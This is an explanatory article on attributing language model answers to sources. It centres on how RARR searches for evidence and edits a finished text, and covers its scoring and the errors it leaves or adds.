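# RARR, ALCE and the limits of inline citation in language model answers

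## What it means to attribute an answer to a source

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next word. It answers questions just as fluently when it has no sound basis for a claim as when it has one. Researchers call the claims it invents hallucinations. Because an invented date looks just like a correct one, a reader has to trust the whole answer or check every claim by hand.

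To attribute a statement is to link it to a source that supports it, so that a reader can check the statement against the source. The usual form is the inline citation, a source marker (often a bracketed number) that the model writes as part of its answer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found inline citations in 62% of them.

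Two early papers attribute text to sources at different stages of writing. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a system that takes a finished text, searches the web for evidence and edits the text where the evidence disagrees with it. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, had models cite passages as they wrote, and built a benchmark called ALCE that scores the citations automatically. Luyu Gao, of Carnegie Mellon University, is first author on RARR, and Tianyu Gao, of Princeton, is first author on ALCE. RARR came out at a conference in 2023, so later papers often cite the two as "Gao et al., 2023a,b", and readers have to check the reference list to see which is which.

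### The "according to" test

To score attribution, RARR and ALCE both build on a rule for when a source supports a statement, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the rule. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P*, which may be a paragraph, several paragraphs or a table, if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

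Their guide for raters illustrates how strict the test is with an encyclopedia passage on the New York City Subway, which gives the opening date only as 1904. The answer "The subway was first opened in 1904" passes, but changing the date to "late 1904" makes the whole answer fail, because nothing in the passage supports "late". The guide also warns raters that machine-written answers can read very well and still contain slight inaccuracies, and tells them to read as they would when proofreading.

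A source can support an answer without stating it word for word. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Raters first use the context to expand the reply into a full statement, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and then apply the test to that statement. A passage that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the release date as November 1968 supports it, even though the passage doesn't mention his age.

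Raters work in two steps. They first read the answer without its source and decide whether they can understand it. They then see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first because raters who could see it tended to use it to fill gaps in a muddled answer. Five people rated each item, and across four datasets, pairs of raters agreed on support in 88% to 92% of cases. Agreement with a pair of experts was lower, at 86% on news summaries and 78% on conversational answers, and the experts were harsher. Many of the disagreements over conversational answers were about names, such as whether a passage about "mayer" can support a claim about John Mayer.

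Scores on the test rise, as they should, when a model is given the relevant passage. A small model with the passage produced attributable answers 88% of the time, counting only answers that raters could understand. The same kind of model without the passage did so 25% of the time.

### Supported and true

Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, so a false statement counts as attributable if the source supports it.

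The best-known illustration comes from GopherCite, a DeepMind system trained to back each answer with a verbatim quotation (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reports the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, even though their instructions, unlike the AIS guide, told them to reject any answer they knew to be false. Their comments suggest that they saw the problem. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to draw out popular misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations, against the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22.2% both truthful and informative. The underlying model,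 without sources, scored 21.2%.

Menick and colleagues trace part of this to the requirement that answers be supported by a quote. Hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so GopherCite has nothing to quote for the truthful answer, while the slogan is easy to find. A debunking page does exist for the idea that people use only a tenth of their brains, and GopherCite quoted it and got the answer right.

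An answer can also be correct without being supported by its source. One reference answer that Rashkin and colleagues examined describes "You'll Never Walk Alone" as a show tune from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The year is right, but raters failed the answer because the accompanying passage, about Liverpool Football Club, names the musical without giving its date.

Attribution measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The main reason for using this measure, according to *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022), is that judging whether a given paragraph supports a claim is manageable, whereas judging whether the claim is factual is very hard for all but the simplest questions. Readers must then decide how far to trust the paragraph. This is sensible, but it protects only readers who make that judgement, and an accurate quotation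 can still mislead them. Menick and colleagues give the examples of a single study that others failed to replicate and a contested opinion that an answer presents as settled. They doubt that a list of approved sources would solve this, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim. Because a claim can be supported by a source and still be wrong, Luyu Gao and colleagues avoid the term "fact-checking" for their own system.

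### Retrieval, context windows and entailment models

Most attribution systems use retrieval, which means searching a collection for passages relevant to a query. Older methods such as BM25 rank passages by the words they share with the query. Dense retrievers convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers and compare those, so a passage can match without using the same words. Bohnet and colleagues tested systems that searched before answering, and the best one with a dense retriever produced attributable answers 17 percentage points more often than the best one with BM25.

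The passages then go into the model's context, the text it receives as input. The context window is the most text a model can take in, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Many of the models in ALCE's 2023 experiments had windows of about 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, far smaller than those of more recent models. With the instructions and two worked examples included, that left room for three or five passages of 100 words each.

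Human raters are slow and expensive, so both RARR and ALCE also use an entailment model, or natural language inference (NLI) model. This classifier decides whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In a test of attribution, the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. For example, a premise that calls Ron Weasley a character in the Harry Potter series does not imply that "Ron Weasley is a President". The claim must follow from the premise alone. Honovich and colleagues (2022) chose this strict reading in *TRUE* because, they argued, truth about the "real world" depends on what the person judging it already knows and believes.

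Their study compared 12 automatic measures on 11 datasets that people had labelled for consistency with a source. Each measure's score was the percentage chance that it ranked a consistent text above an inconsistent one, so random guessing would score 50 and a perfect measure 100. A large entailment model averaged 81.5, while counting shared words averaged 63.8. RARR and ALCE use a related model trained on a wider mix of data.

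An average of 81.5 still means many mistakes, some of them similar to the "late 1904" error. In one case, the source called "philately" the English version of a French word, while the text under test called it a French word. All three of the best measures failed to detect the error. Scores also fell when the source was longer than about 200 words. Each of ALCE's 100-word passages is shorter than that, but several combined can exceed it.

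Bohnet and colleagues compared an entailment model's attribution scores with human AIS scores. The two correlated at 0.96 across whole systems, but the correlation across individual answers was much lower and varied from system to system. An entailment model is therefore a reasonable way to rank systems but a doubtful way to check an individual citation.

### Three orders of work

Attribution systems differ most basically in when they look for sources.

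In the **retrieve-then-write** approach, the system searches with the user's question, and the model composes its answer from the results. This is by far the most common arrangement, used in 58% of the 126 works in the survey by Schreieder and colleagues that draw on outside sources. ALCE's basic system, VANILLA, works this way, giving the model a handful of numbered passages and instructing it to cite them by number. However, Luyu Gao and colleagues point to earlier studies in which such models added material of their own, ignored the documents or even contradicted them.

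**Cite while writing.** Here the search happens in the middle of the answer. In ALCE's version, INLINESEARCH, the model issues a query, receives the best-matching passage, writes a statement that cites it, and then searches again for the next statement. Each passage leaves the context after use, to save space. Only 4% of the surveyed works search in this way. (VANILLA also writes its markers as it goes, but all its searching is over before the first word.)

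In some systems, the model first answers from what it learned in training, and the system then looks for passages that support the answer. This is usually called post-hoc attribution, and it accounts for 18% of the surveyed works. RARR takes this approach and also edits the answer. ALCE includes a system of this type, POSTCITE, mainly for comparison. In the remaining 20% of works, the user supplies the documents, so the system does not search for them.

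Bohnet and colleagues compared searching before answering with searching afterwards, using questions that people had typed into Google. They also tested a system that generates the answer and the web address of its source from memory, then picks a paragraph from that page. Raters applied the AIS test to 1,000 answers from each system.

| System | Attributable, by human AIS | Answer matches the reference exactly |
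|---|---|---|
| Retrieve and then write | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| Write and then find sources | 55.6% | 49.5% |
| Answer and web address from memory | 46.0% | 50.1% |

Writing first gave the expected answer more often than retrieving first, but the system then had more trouble finding a paragraph to support it. When an entailment model chose the source from the top 50 passages, attribution rose to 59.0% for writing first and 71.4% for retrieving first, so a gap remained. The comparison is not clean, because the system that wrote first used a model with 540 billion parameters and 64 example questions per prompt, while the one that retrieved first used a model with 3 billion parameters trained on the full question set. Exact matching is also a crude measure, since some reference answers were out of date and some questions had several good answers.

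Writing the answer first and finding sources afterwards has the practical advantage of working on any model's output without changing the model. Luyu Gao and colleagues make this argument for RARR.

### The first systems to cite

The first large models to show their sources appeared between December 2021 and March 2022. Their builders meant the sources to help paid raters as much as readers, because they were training the models on human judgments of answers, and a rater who is given a factual answer without sources has to research it. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) argues most directly that references let raters assess accuracy without "a difficult and subjective process of independent research".

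WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that operated a text-only web browser. It could search, follow links, scroll and quote extracts, and it wrote its answers from those extracts. Raters preferred its answers 56% of the time over those of the people who had demonstrated the browser, and 69% of the time over the top-voted answers on Reddit.

Three months later, GopherCite narrowed the evidence to a single exact quotation, which takes less effort to check than a whole page. Raters found its answers plausible and supported for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. Bohnet and colleagues find the 80% hard to interpret because it covers only 115 of the 307 questions that went to raters. Menick and colleagues note that their method does nothing to ensure that the model made the claim because of the quotation, a separate property called citation faithfulness.

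WebGPT did much better than GopherCite on the TruthfulQA questions, although the two teams scored answers differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. WebGPT's answers were both true and informative 54% of the time, clearly ahead of plain GPT-3. WebGPT could run several searches and choose what to quote, and its raters had instructions to look for trustworthy references, while GopherCite worked from whatever Google returned for the question as typed. How a system finds its sources may affect the truth of its answers more than whether it displays those sources.

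Google's LaMDA, a family of dialogue models from January 2022, was the closest predecessor to RARR. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, measured groundedness, the share of responses making claims about the world that authoritative sources could support. They noted that a grounded response may still be wrong, but that it lets users judge a claim by the reliability of its source. LaMDA drafted a response and then revised it using the results from its search tools, whereas most systems of the time gave the model search results before it wrote. It learned to do this from examples of people researching and correcting such drafts by hand. RARR applies the same sequence to text from any model and replaces most of that training with a few worked examples in a prompt.

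## How RARR finds evidence and revises a finished text

RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision) begins with a text that another model has already written. Luyu Gao and colleagues call its task Editing for Attribution. The input is a passage *x*, and the output is a revised passage *y* and an attribution report *A*, a short list of snippets from web pages that support *y*.

The RARR paper's first example is a sentence that gives the marathon world record as 2:01:39, set by Eliud Kipchoge of Kenya in 2018. Kipchoge ran 2:01:09 in 2022, so the revision changes only the time and the year. The attribution report lists two snippets, one from Wikipedia identifying Kipchoge as a Kenyan runner and one from NPR about the new record. The list is separate from the text, so RARR does not write inline citations. The task does not require a report to record which snippet supports which part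 of the text, but if one does, a developer could turn that record into inline markers.

A good revision must do well on both attribution, discussed in the previous section, and preservation, meaning how much of the original's intent and wording survives the editing. If only attribution counted, a system could get a perfect score by replacing the text with any document it had found, since every document supports itself. Preservation matters most when an answer is nearly right. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that when the only fault is one unsupported detail, a local correction saves more of the useful work than a new answer would.

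RARR has a research stage, which writes questions about the text and searches for evidence, and a revision stage, which compares the text with the evidence and edits it. One language model writes the questions, makes the comparisons and edits the text, with a different prompt for each job. The original system used Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. The researchers used few-shot prompting instead of training the model for these jobs. They wrote a handful of worked examples for each job by hand, placed the new input after them, and let the model continue the pattern. They adjusted the prompts after checking results on about a dozen texts. The method needs only a capable model and a search engine, so both are easy to swap. The public code from CMU, Google Research, and UC Irvine uses OpenAI's models and Microsoft's Bing.

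The easiest way to follow the system is through a worked example that appears in all three prompts. It is a four-sentence passage about the nose, which states that airflow switches back and forth between the nostrils, that during sleep it switches about every 45 minutes, that this prevents a buildup of mucus, and that the switching is called the nasal cycle. The researchers wrote the example themselves, so it shows what each step is meant to produce, which may differ from what PaLM produces on a new text.

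### From text to questions

The first step takes the passage *x* and returns a list of questions to search for. Its prompt has six worked examples, each a short text followed by the searches someone might run to verify it. The passage about the nose has four: whether the nose switches between nostrils, how often it switches, why it switches, and what the nasal cycle is.

RARR doesn't search for evidence on a claim or correct it unless a question covers it, so this step aims to cover every claim. RARR runs the prompt three times and pools the questions. It samples at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the model's choice of words, so one run may produce a question that another misses.

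Luyu Gao and colleagues also tried the simpler method of searching with the text itself. When they used the whole passage as a single query, the results tended to miss the doubtful details. Searching with one sentence at a time is more precise, but it tends to find pages that repeat the sentence. In their example, a sentence claiming that California produces the most peaches led to an article that agreed with it. The question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article, which said that South Carolina had overtaken California. A page with a different answer is more likely to appear when the query leaves out the claimed answer, as the nasal question about timing does by not mentioning 45 minutes.

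Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* that generated questions are often irrelevant or incomplete. In their example, an answer describes Mount Rainier as a dangerous volcano. The generated questions include how tall the mountain is, which is irrelevant to the answer, but not why it is dangerous. Their system, FIDES, keeps RARR's revision stage but drops the questions. It splits the answer into sentences, replaces pronouns with the names they stand for, breaks each sentence into single facts and searches with those facts.

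This should cover the text more fully, and Yan and colleagues report scores more than 14% above those of earlier methods on average. But a single fact is still a statement, so searching with it could bring back the peach problem. This would not show up in their scores, which measure whether evidence supports the text rather than whether the text is true.

### From questions to snippets

For each question, RARR runs a Google search and keeps the first five pages. It slides a four-sentence window down each page, restarting at every heading, and takes the text at each position as a candidate snippet. A relevance model, a smaller language model trained on pairs of search queries and passages, scores how well each candidate fits the question. RARR keeps only the highest-scoring candidate.

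RARR cuts pages into windows so that the later steps, and eventually the reader, have a few sentences to check instead of a whole page. It ranks the windows because a search engine ranks only whole pages, and the relevant sentence may be far down the best one. The ranking does not measure whether a page is trustworthy, but users who care about that can restrict the search to a chosen collection of documents.

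The worked example supplies two sentences from a Live Science article for the question "How often do your nostrils switch?" According to the article, one nostril becomes congested while the other clears, and a small 2016 study found that the pattern switches about every two hours on average.

### Deciding whether to edit

The agreement model receives the current text, a question and the snippet for that question. It checks whether the text and the snippet imply the same answer to the question, then returns either agreement or disagreement. In the nasal example, the text implies 45 minutes and the snippet implies about two hours, so they disagree.

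The prompt has the model write out these answers before the verdict, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model produces its reasoning before its conclusion. Tying the comparison to one question also keeps it narrow. The snippet mentions congestion and the passage does not, but that difference is irrelevant to the question of how often the nostrils switch.

The agreement model is meant to prevent needless edits. An editor given a snippet and told to fix the text will usually change something. When Luyu Gao and colleagues removed the agreement model, the editor rewrote a sentence that said ocean currents had brought a particular starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The snippet it used was a general remark about marine species travelling in ships' ballast water, and did not contradict the original sentence.

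Agreement is a looser standard than the "according to" test for attribution. In one worked example in the prompt, the question is who produced a song from the film *Dirty Dancing*. The snippet mentions a remix "by producer Michael Lloyd", and the conclusion given is that Lloyd produced the song. A strict rater would probably object that producing a remix is not the same as producing the original.

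Unlike an entailment model, the agreement model also has no "neither" option for a snippet that fails to answer the question. All eight worked examples in its prompt use a snippet that gives an answer, four agreeing with the text and four disagreeing, so none shows how to handle a snippet that doesn't. If the model treats such a snippet as no disagreement, the claim stays unchanged, so RARR tends to keep claims that it cannot support. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a similar procedure for correcting long research reports, but with a third option. The procedure keeps claims that the evidence supports, corrects those that the evidence contradicts, and qualifies or removes the rest.

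### Making the edit

The edit model runs only when the snippet has been judged to disagree with the text. It receives the same text, question and snippet, and returns a new version of the whole text. Its prompt contains seven worked examples and ends with the words "This suggests", so the model has to start by identifying the error. In the nasal example, it identifies the switching time of 45 minutes as wrong, then rewrites the passage with "2 hours" instead and leaves the other three sentences unchanged.

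The model names the faulty words before editing, which discourages it from rewriting more than it needs to. Even so, it sometimes produces a text that resembles the snippet far more than it resembles the original. Huang gives this as RARR's main limitation, since an edit can be supported by a source and still change what the text was meant to convey.

As a further safeguard, RARR measures the edit distance between the old and new versions, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. It rejects the edit if this distance exceeds 50 characters or half the length of the original text. The half-length limit is stricter for texts under 100 characters. The nasal example is about 170 characters long, so its limit is 50, and changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" takes only seven single-character edits.

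The limit is crude because it allows a short edit that reverses the meaning of a sentence, and it blocks a long edit even when the text needs it. It also applies to each edit separately, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

The worked examples also show how narrow the editor's changes are. One passage states that an Indian company, Phoenix Mills, dates from 1854 and has a history of over 160 years. The snippet gives 1905 as the founding year. The sample correction changes the year but leaves "over 160" in the next sentence, which no longer fits the founding date.

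### One snippet at a time

RARR works through the snippets in sequence, comparing each with the text as revised so far and editing the text if the two disagree. Another example from the paper, about the children's comedy *Millie Inbetween*, shows both outcomes. The input text says that the programme premiered on 24 February 2014 on CBBC. The snippet for the first question gives 1 October 2014, so the editor changes the date. The snippet for the second describes a CBBC sitcom, so the agreement model finds no conflict with the channel and the editor does not run.

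Because RARR edits the latest version of the text, it doesn't have to merge separate rewrites of the same passage. It also avoids making the same correction twice, since a second snippet with the same date would match the revised text.

The order of the evidence can matter when sources conflict, however. Suppose one snippet gives October and a later one, found through a differently worded question, gives November. The first edit puts October into the text, and the second replaces it with November. RARR has no step that weighs the two against each other, and Luyu Gao and colleagues count a statement as attributed if any source supports it, even if another contradicts it.

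Some other editors use all the evidence at once. *PURR* (2023) describes one that processes each snippet separately and then combines them as it writes a single revision, so conflicting snippets are at least available to the editor at the same time.

The worked example checks only the timing claim in the passage about nostrils, so the corrected version still gives the prevention of mucus as the reason for the cycle. A full run would also have to check that claim by asking why the nostrils switch. If the search led to the same Live Science article, the best snippet would probably be the one in which a doctor explains that nobody is sure. The agreement model would then have to classify that snippet as agreeing or disagreeing with the passage's confident explanation. It disagrees, but none of the worked examples covers a case like this.

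### Choosing the attribution report

RARR may collect too many snippets for a reader to read comfortably, so it puts at most five in the report. Luyu Gao and colleagues chose this limit after checking 30 examples by hand and finding that five snippets were enough to support the whole text.

To choose them, RARR reuses the relevance model. Let *S*(*q*, *e*) be the relevance score of snippet *e* for question *q*. For a set of snippets *A* and questions *q*1 to *q*N, the coverage is

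```
Cover(A) = sum over i = 1..N of  [ max over e in A of  S(q_i, e) ]
```

RARR scores a set of snippets by taking the highest score that any snippet in the set achieves on each question and adding these up. It tries every set of up to five snippets and keeps the one with the highest total. This is quick because ten snippets allow only 637 such sets.

Adding up the best score for each question keeps the report from filling with near-copies, because a snippet adds much more to the total when it covers a new point than when it repeats one already covered. The following example uses invented scores and limits the report to two snippets.

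| Snippet | Does it switch? | How often? | What is the cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general article on the nose | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B: the two-hour figure | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| C: definition of the nasal cycle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Snippets A and B together score 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0, and B and C score 1.9. A and C score 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4, the highest total of the three pairs.

They also leave out snippet B, which prompted the edit. The formula scores snippets by their relevance to the questions, and a snippet can be relevant to how often the nostrils switch without giving the two-hour figure. When a run collects more than five snippets, the report can omit the evidence for a change RARR has just made. A record of which snippet led to which edit would avoid this, but the formula does not use one.

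A report also does not guarantee that every sentence has support, because RARR keeps claims it could not attribute. Luyu Gao and colleagues recommend marking those claims, using either an automatic attribution score or the relevance scores. Without the marks, readers may assume that the sources listed under a passage support all of it.

### The whole loop

```
RARR(x):
    questions = pool of 3 runs of generate_questions(x)

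    evidence = empty list
    for each q in questions:
        pages    = first 5 search results for q
        snippets = four-sentence windows from pages
        e        = snippet with the highest S(q, e)
        add (q, e) to evidence

    y = x
    for each (q, e) in evidence:
        if y and e disagree on the answer to q:
            new_y = edit(y, q, e)
            if edit_distance(y, new_y) <= min(50, length(x) / 2):
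                y = new_y

    A = set of at most 5 snippets with the highest Cover(A)
    return y, A
```

For conversations, RARR uses a second set of prompts that includes the earlier turns as context and limits the checking to the latest reply. Without those turns, a search question generated from a reply such as "he moved to Manchester" could not identify the person.

The loop takes a lot of computation. Even if the three runs produced only the same four questions about the nasal cycle, RARR would call the large model three times to write them, four times to compare the text with a snippet, and up to four times to edit. It would also run four searches and process up to 20 pages. Pooling the runs usually adds more questions. Luyu Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest training a smaller model to do the work. *PURR* uses one small trained model for editing and another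 for writing questions.

No step in the loop requires the evidence to be real. The public code includes a setting in which a language model invents the snippets, so developers can try the system without paying for search. The instructions warn them never to use this setting for actual attribution.

### Checking the two-hour correction

The nasal-cycle correction is less clearly a success than it looks, because the two-hour figure in the Live Science article matches only the waking average in the research behind it. For *Measuring and Characterizing the Human Nasal Cycle* (2016), Kahana-Zweig, Geva-Sagiv and colleagues recorded the airflow in each nostril of 33 healthy people for about a day. On average, one nostril stayed dominant for 2.02 hours while people were awake and 4.5 hours while they slept.

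RARR's example changes the figure in a sentence about sleep from 45 minutes to two hours, which is closer but still less than half of what the study found. The revised sentence would also fail the "according to" test, because the snippet does not mention sleep.

The error starts with the question, which asks how often the nostrils switch but leaves out the passage's qualifier, "when you sleep". The search then finds a general average of two hours, the agreement model correctly detects that this conflicts with the passage's 45 minutes, and the editor puts the new number into a sentence that still begins "when you sleep". No later step compares the finished sentence with the whole snippet. Asking how often the nostrils switch during sleep might have led the search to the 4.5-hour figure.

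## What RARR's revisions gained and what they got wrong

The nasal-cycle example shows one way RARR can fail, but not how well it usually works. To measure that, Luyu Gao and colleagues scored its revisions for attribution and preservation. The main results come from human ratings, and the smaller experiments used automatic measures.

### Scoring a revision

In its original form, the AIS test passes or fails a whole answer. For RARR, raters applied it to one sentence at a time, so a revision can earn partial credit:

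```
Attribution(y, A) = average over sentences s in y of AIS(s, A)
```

Here *y* is the revised text and *A* is the attribution report. AIS(*s*, *A*) is 1 if the report fully supports sentence *s* and 0 otherwise, so the score is the percentage of sentences the report fully supports.

The automatic version replaces the rater with an entailment model:

```
AutoAttribution(y, A) = average over s in y of [ max over e in A of NLI(e, s) ]
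```

NLI(*e*, *s*) is the model's probability that snippet *e* implies sentence *s*. Another model first rewrites each sentence to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. Only the best single snippet counts, so a sentence that needs two snippets may score poorly even if the report contains both. The automatic scores correlated with human judgments at 0.74 but were higher than the human ones. PaLM's unedited answers to one set of questions scored 45.6 automatically and 35.4 with human raters.

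The preservation score keeps a system from earning full marks by pasting in a source:

```
Preservation(x, y) = Intent(x, y) × max(0, 1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x))
```

Lev is the edit distance in characters. Intent is 1 if a rater decides that the revision completely preserves what the original text *x* was meant to convey, and 0 if it does so only somewhat or not at all. Raters ignore differences in factual detail when they judge intent. For example, two passages that give the British health service's budget as £176.5 billion and £118 billion still count as very similar, because both say how the service is funded and what it costs. Correcting a fact therefore doesn't lower the intent score, and introducing a factual error doesn't lower it either.

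In one example, PaLM wrote two sentences about India's 7th Central Pay Commission. The first names the judge who headed it, and the second dates the commission to 2014 and its report to 2016. RARR found a snippet that names the judge but dates the report to November 2015, so the original passage scores 50% on attribution. RARR changed "2016" to "2015", which raises attribution to 100%. The edit changes one character in 131, so preservation is 1 × (1 − 1/131), or about 0.99. Another editor, EFEC, reduced the passage to one sentence dating the commission to 2014. This also scores 100% on attribution, but 0 on preservation, because it omits the judge and the report.

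The combined score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation, which is low if either one is low.

### What the raters found

The test texts contained mistakes that models had made on their own. PaLM wrote long answers to factual questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and chains of reasoning for the yes/no questions in StrategyQA. LaMDA answered the last question in conversations from the QReCC dataset. Each of the three settings had 150 test passages.

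RARR was compared with two other systems, EFEC and LaMDA. Thorne and Vlachos built EFEC (Evidence-based Factual Error Correction) in 2021 by training an editor on Wikipedia passages. EFEC received the evidence that RARR had found, so the comparison between them mainly tests how well each one edits. LaMDA ran its own searches before revising, so its starting scores differ.

| Texts | System | Attribution, before → after | Intent preserved | Combined score |
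|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0% | 17.1 |
| NQ | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0% | 24.9 |
| NQ | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0% | 57.0 |
| StrategyQA | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0% | 7.1 |
| StrategyQA | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 40.0% | 30.0 |
| StrategyQA | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6% | 45.9 |
| QReCC | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7% | 31.9 |
| QReCC | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 21.3% | 16.6 |
| QReCC | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6% | 41.5 |

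RARR raised attribution by 8.0 points on NQ, 7.0 on StrategyQA and 15.1 on QReCC. (The paper's text gives the largest gain as 13 points, which does not match its table.) EFEC gained more on all three datasets, but it and LaMDA preserved the original intent in only 6% to 40% of cases. EFEC was trained on single sentences, and it often squeezed a whole passage into one sentence or dropped the later ones. Luyu Gao and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that earlier systems were not designed for the task, rather than as proof that RARR is the best method.

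The combined score makes RARR look better than the attribution figures alone would. A system that found the same evidence but changed nothing would have perfect preservation and, with the starting attribution scores in the table, a combined score of 52.3 on NQ, 39.4 on StrategyQA and 23.3 on QReCC. RARR's editing therefore adds 18 points to the combined score on QReCC but less than five on NQ. EFEC scores lower than the system with no editing on NQ and StrategyQA.

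To see how much better an editor could do, the researchers corrected 30 of the NQ passages by hand until they judged every sentence attributable. These revisions scored 88 for preservation and 93.6 combined, against RARR's combined score of 57.0. Almost all of the gap is in attribution. RARR's preservation score on NQ was 83.1, close to the hand editors', but more than half of the sentences in its revised passages still lacked full support.

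The main results come from one run, with one rater per passage. Across three further runs on NQ, automatic attribution had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so chance variation is unlikely to explain a gain of eight points. The gains varied more between datasets for passages written by GPT-3, where automatic attribution rose by 8.9 points on NQ but only 3.7 on StrategyQA and 4.7 on QReCC.

The researchers also tested whether the revised texts were still useful for answering questions. They gave PaLM each NQ question with the revised passage and asked it to extract a short answer. Accuracy was about 5% higher than with the original passages. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell by up to 2.6% for all the revision systems.

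### What each component contributes

Without the agreement model, RARR has to revise the text for every snippet. On NQ, this lowered automatic attribution after editing from 54.9 to 50.6 and the edit-distance part of preservation from 89.6 to 82.6. On StrategyQA, the extra edits raised attribution by 1.8 points but lowered preservation by 6.5 points. When an NQ passage already had near-perfect attribution, the full system made no edit in 90% of cases.

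The results for question generation are harder to interpret. Searching with the whole passage worked badly, but searching with each sentence gave almost the same combined score as searching with questions on NQ (67.8 against 68.1, using automatic measures) and a slightly higher one on StrategyQA (61.2 against 60.0). Sentence searches tend to find pages that repeat the sentence, so the text has more support before editing and needs fewer edits.

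This is the same confirmation bias as in the peach example. There, the generated question found the newer article, so RARR had to edit the text, which lowered its preservation score. The search that found the more current answer therefore got the lower combined score. That score depends only on how well the text is supported and how little RARR changed it, not on whether it is correct.

A second experiment gives a better reason to search with questions than with sentences from the answer. Many of PaLM's answers resemble Wikipedia, so their sentences work well as search terms for Wikipedia pages. When Wikipedia was excluded from the results, the combined score on NQ fell by 7.5 points for sentence searches and by 3.8 for question searches.

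Model size matters most in the editor. Replacing the 540-billion-parameter PaLM with a 62-billion-parameter version throughout cut the attribution gain on NQ from 9.3 points to 4.0, but using the smaller model only to write questions left it at 8.7. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) identifies the same dependence on model size as a problem for much smaller systems, since models below 8 billion parameters correct themselves only with help from a strong external checker.

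### Errors that editing leaves or adds

RARR was best at correcting names and numbers. For example, after finding a page about the song "If She Knew What She Wants", it changed the writer's name from Henry Roth to Jules Shear. But its tendency to swap names also caused errors when the evidence was misleading. One text correctly said that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search returned a page promoting the show on MeTV, a channel that carries reruns, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV but kept the dates.

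The revision prompt in *Return or Revise?* (2026) might have prevented this. It instructs the model to keep an answer exactly as written when the evidence is insufficient, irrelevant, ambiguous or conflicting, and to replace it only when the evidence clearly supports another. But the instruction helps only if the model classifies the MeTV page as irrelevant, which RARR's agreement model did not. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) attributes part of the problem to relying on a single search channel, because the revision then inherits that channel's biases and gaps.

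RARR can also correct a fact without correcting the reasoning that depends on it. Asked whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five on his fingers, PaLM reasoned that he has five fingers, so one hand is enough. RARR found a page saying that he has four and changed the number, but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand. The first sentence is now better attributed, but the answer no longer follows from it. Luyu Gao and colleagues suspect that failures like these two explain the fall in accuracy on StrategyQA.

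RARR did little or nothing to improve attribution on some kinds of text. On news summaries, the automatic attribution score fell slightly, from 18.3 to 16.9. The summaries often mention obscure people, and searching for "where does John Doe live" can turn up a different John Doe. On answers to questions from an online forum, the score rose only from 18.5 to 18.9. Many of those answers are opinions, and some rest on a false premise and need a complete rewrite, which the limit on edit distance rules out. Even obvious claims, such as that video games require electricity, can be hard to support because few web pages include them.

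### Keep, rewrite or delete

Luyu Gao and colleagues list RARR's tendency to keep unsupported claims as a limitation, but point out that deleting them all would also be wrong, since remarks like "I agree" need no source.

Several systems from 2026 do delete unsupported claims. *Wyvern* (2026), which writes illustrated reports, splits its text into single claims, rewrites those that are imprecise and removes those without support. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system for writing fact-checking articles in which an editor can rewrite an unsupported sentence, give it a better citation or remove it. An entailment model then looks for sources for any factual sentences without a citation, and attaches a source only if the source implies the sentence.

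*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared these choices on 916 answers that a detector had flagged as containing unsupported content. A Qwen-2.5 model with 32 billion parameters checked each claim against the source text. The researchers then deleted the failing claims, replaced them with text from the source, or had a smaller Qwen model rewrite them. When the larger Qwen model judged the results, deletion reduced the share of answers with unsupported content by 39 percentage points and rewriting reduced it by 28, but deletion kept 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. With judges from the Llama and Gemma families, the order was the same but the effects were much smaller.

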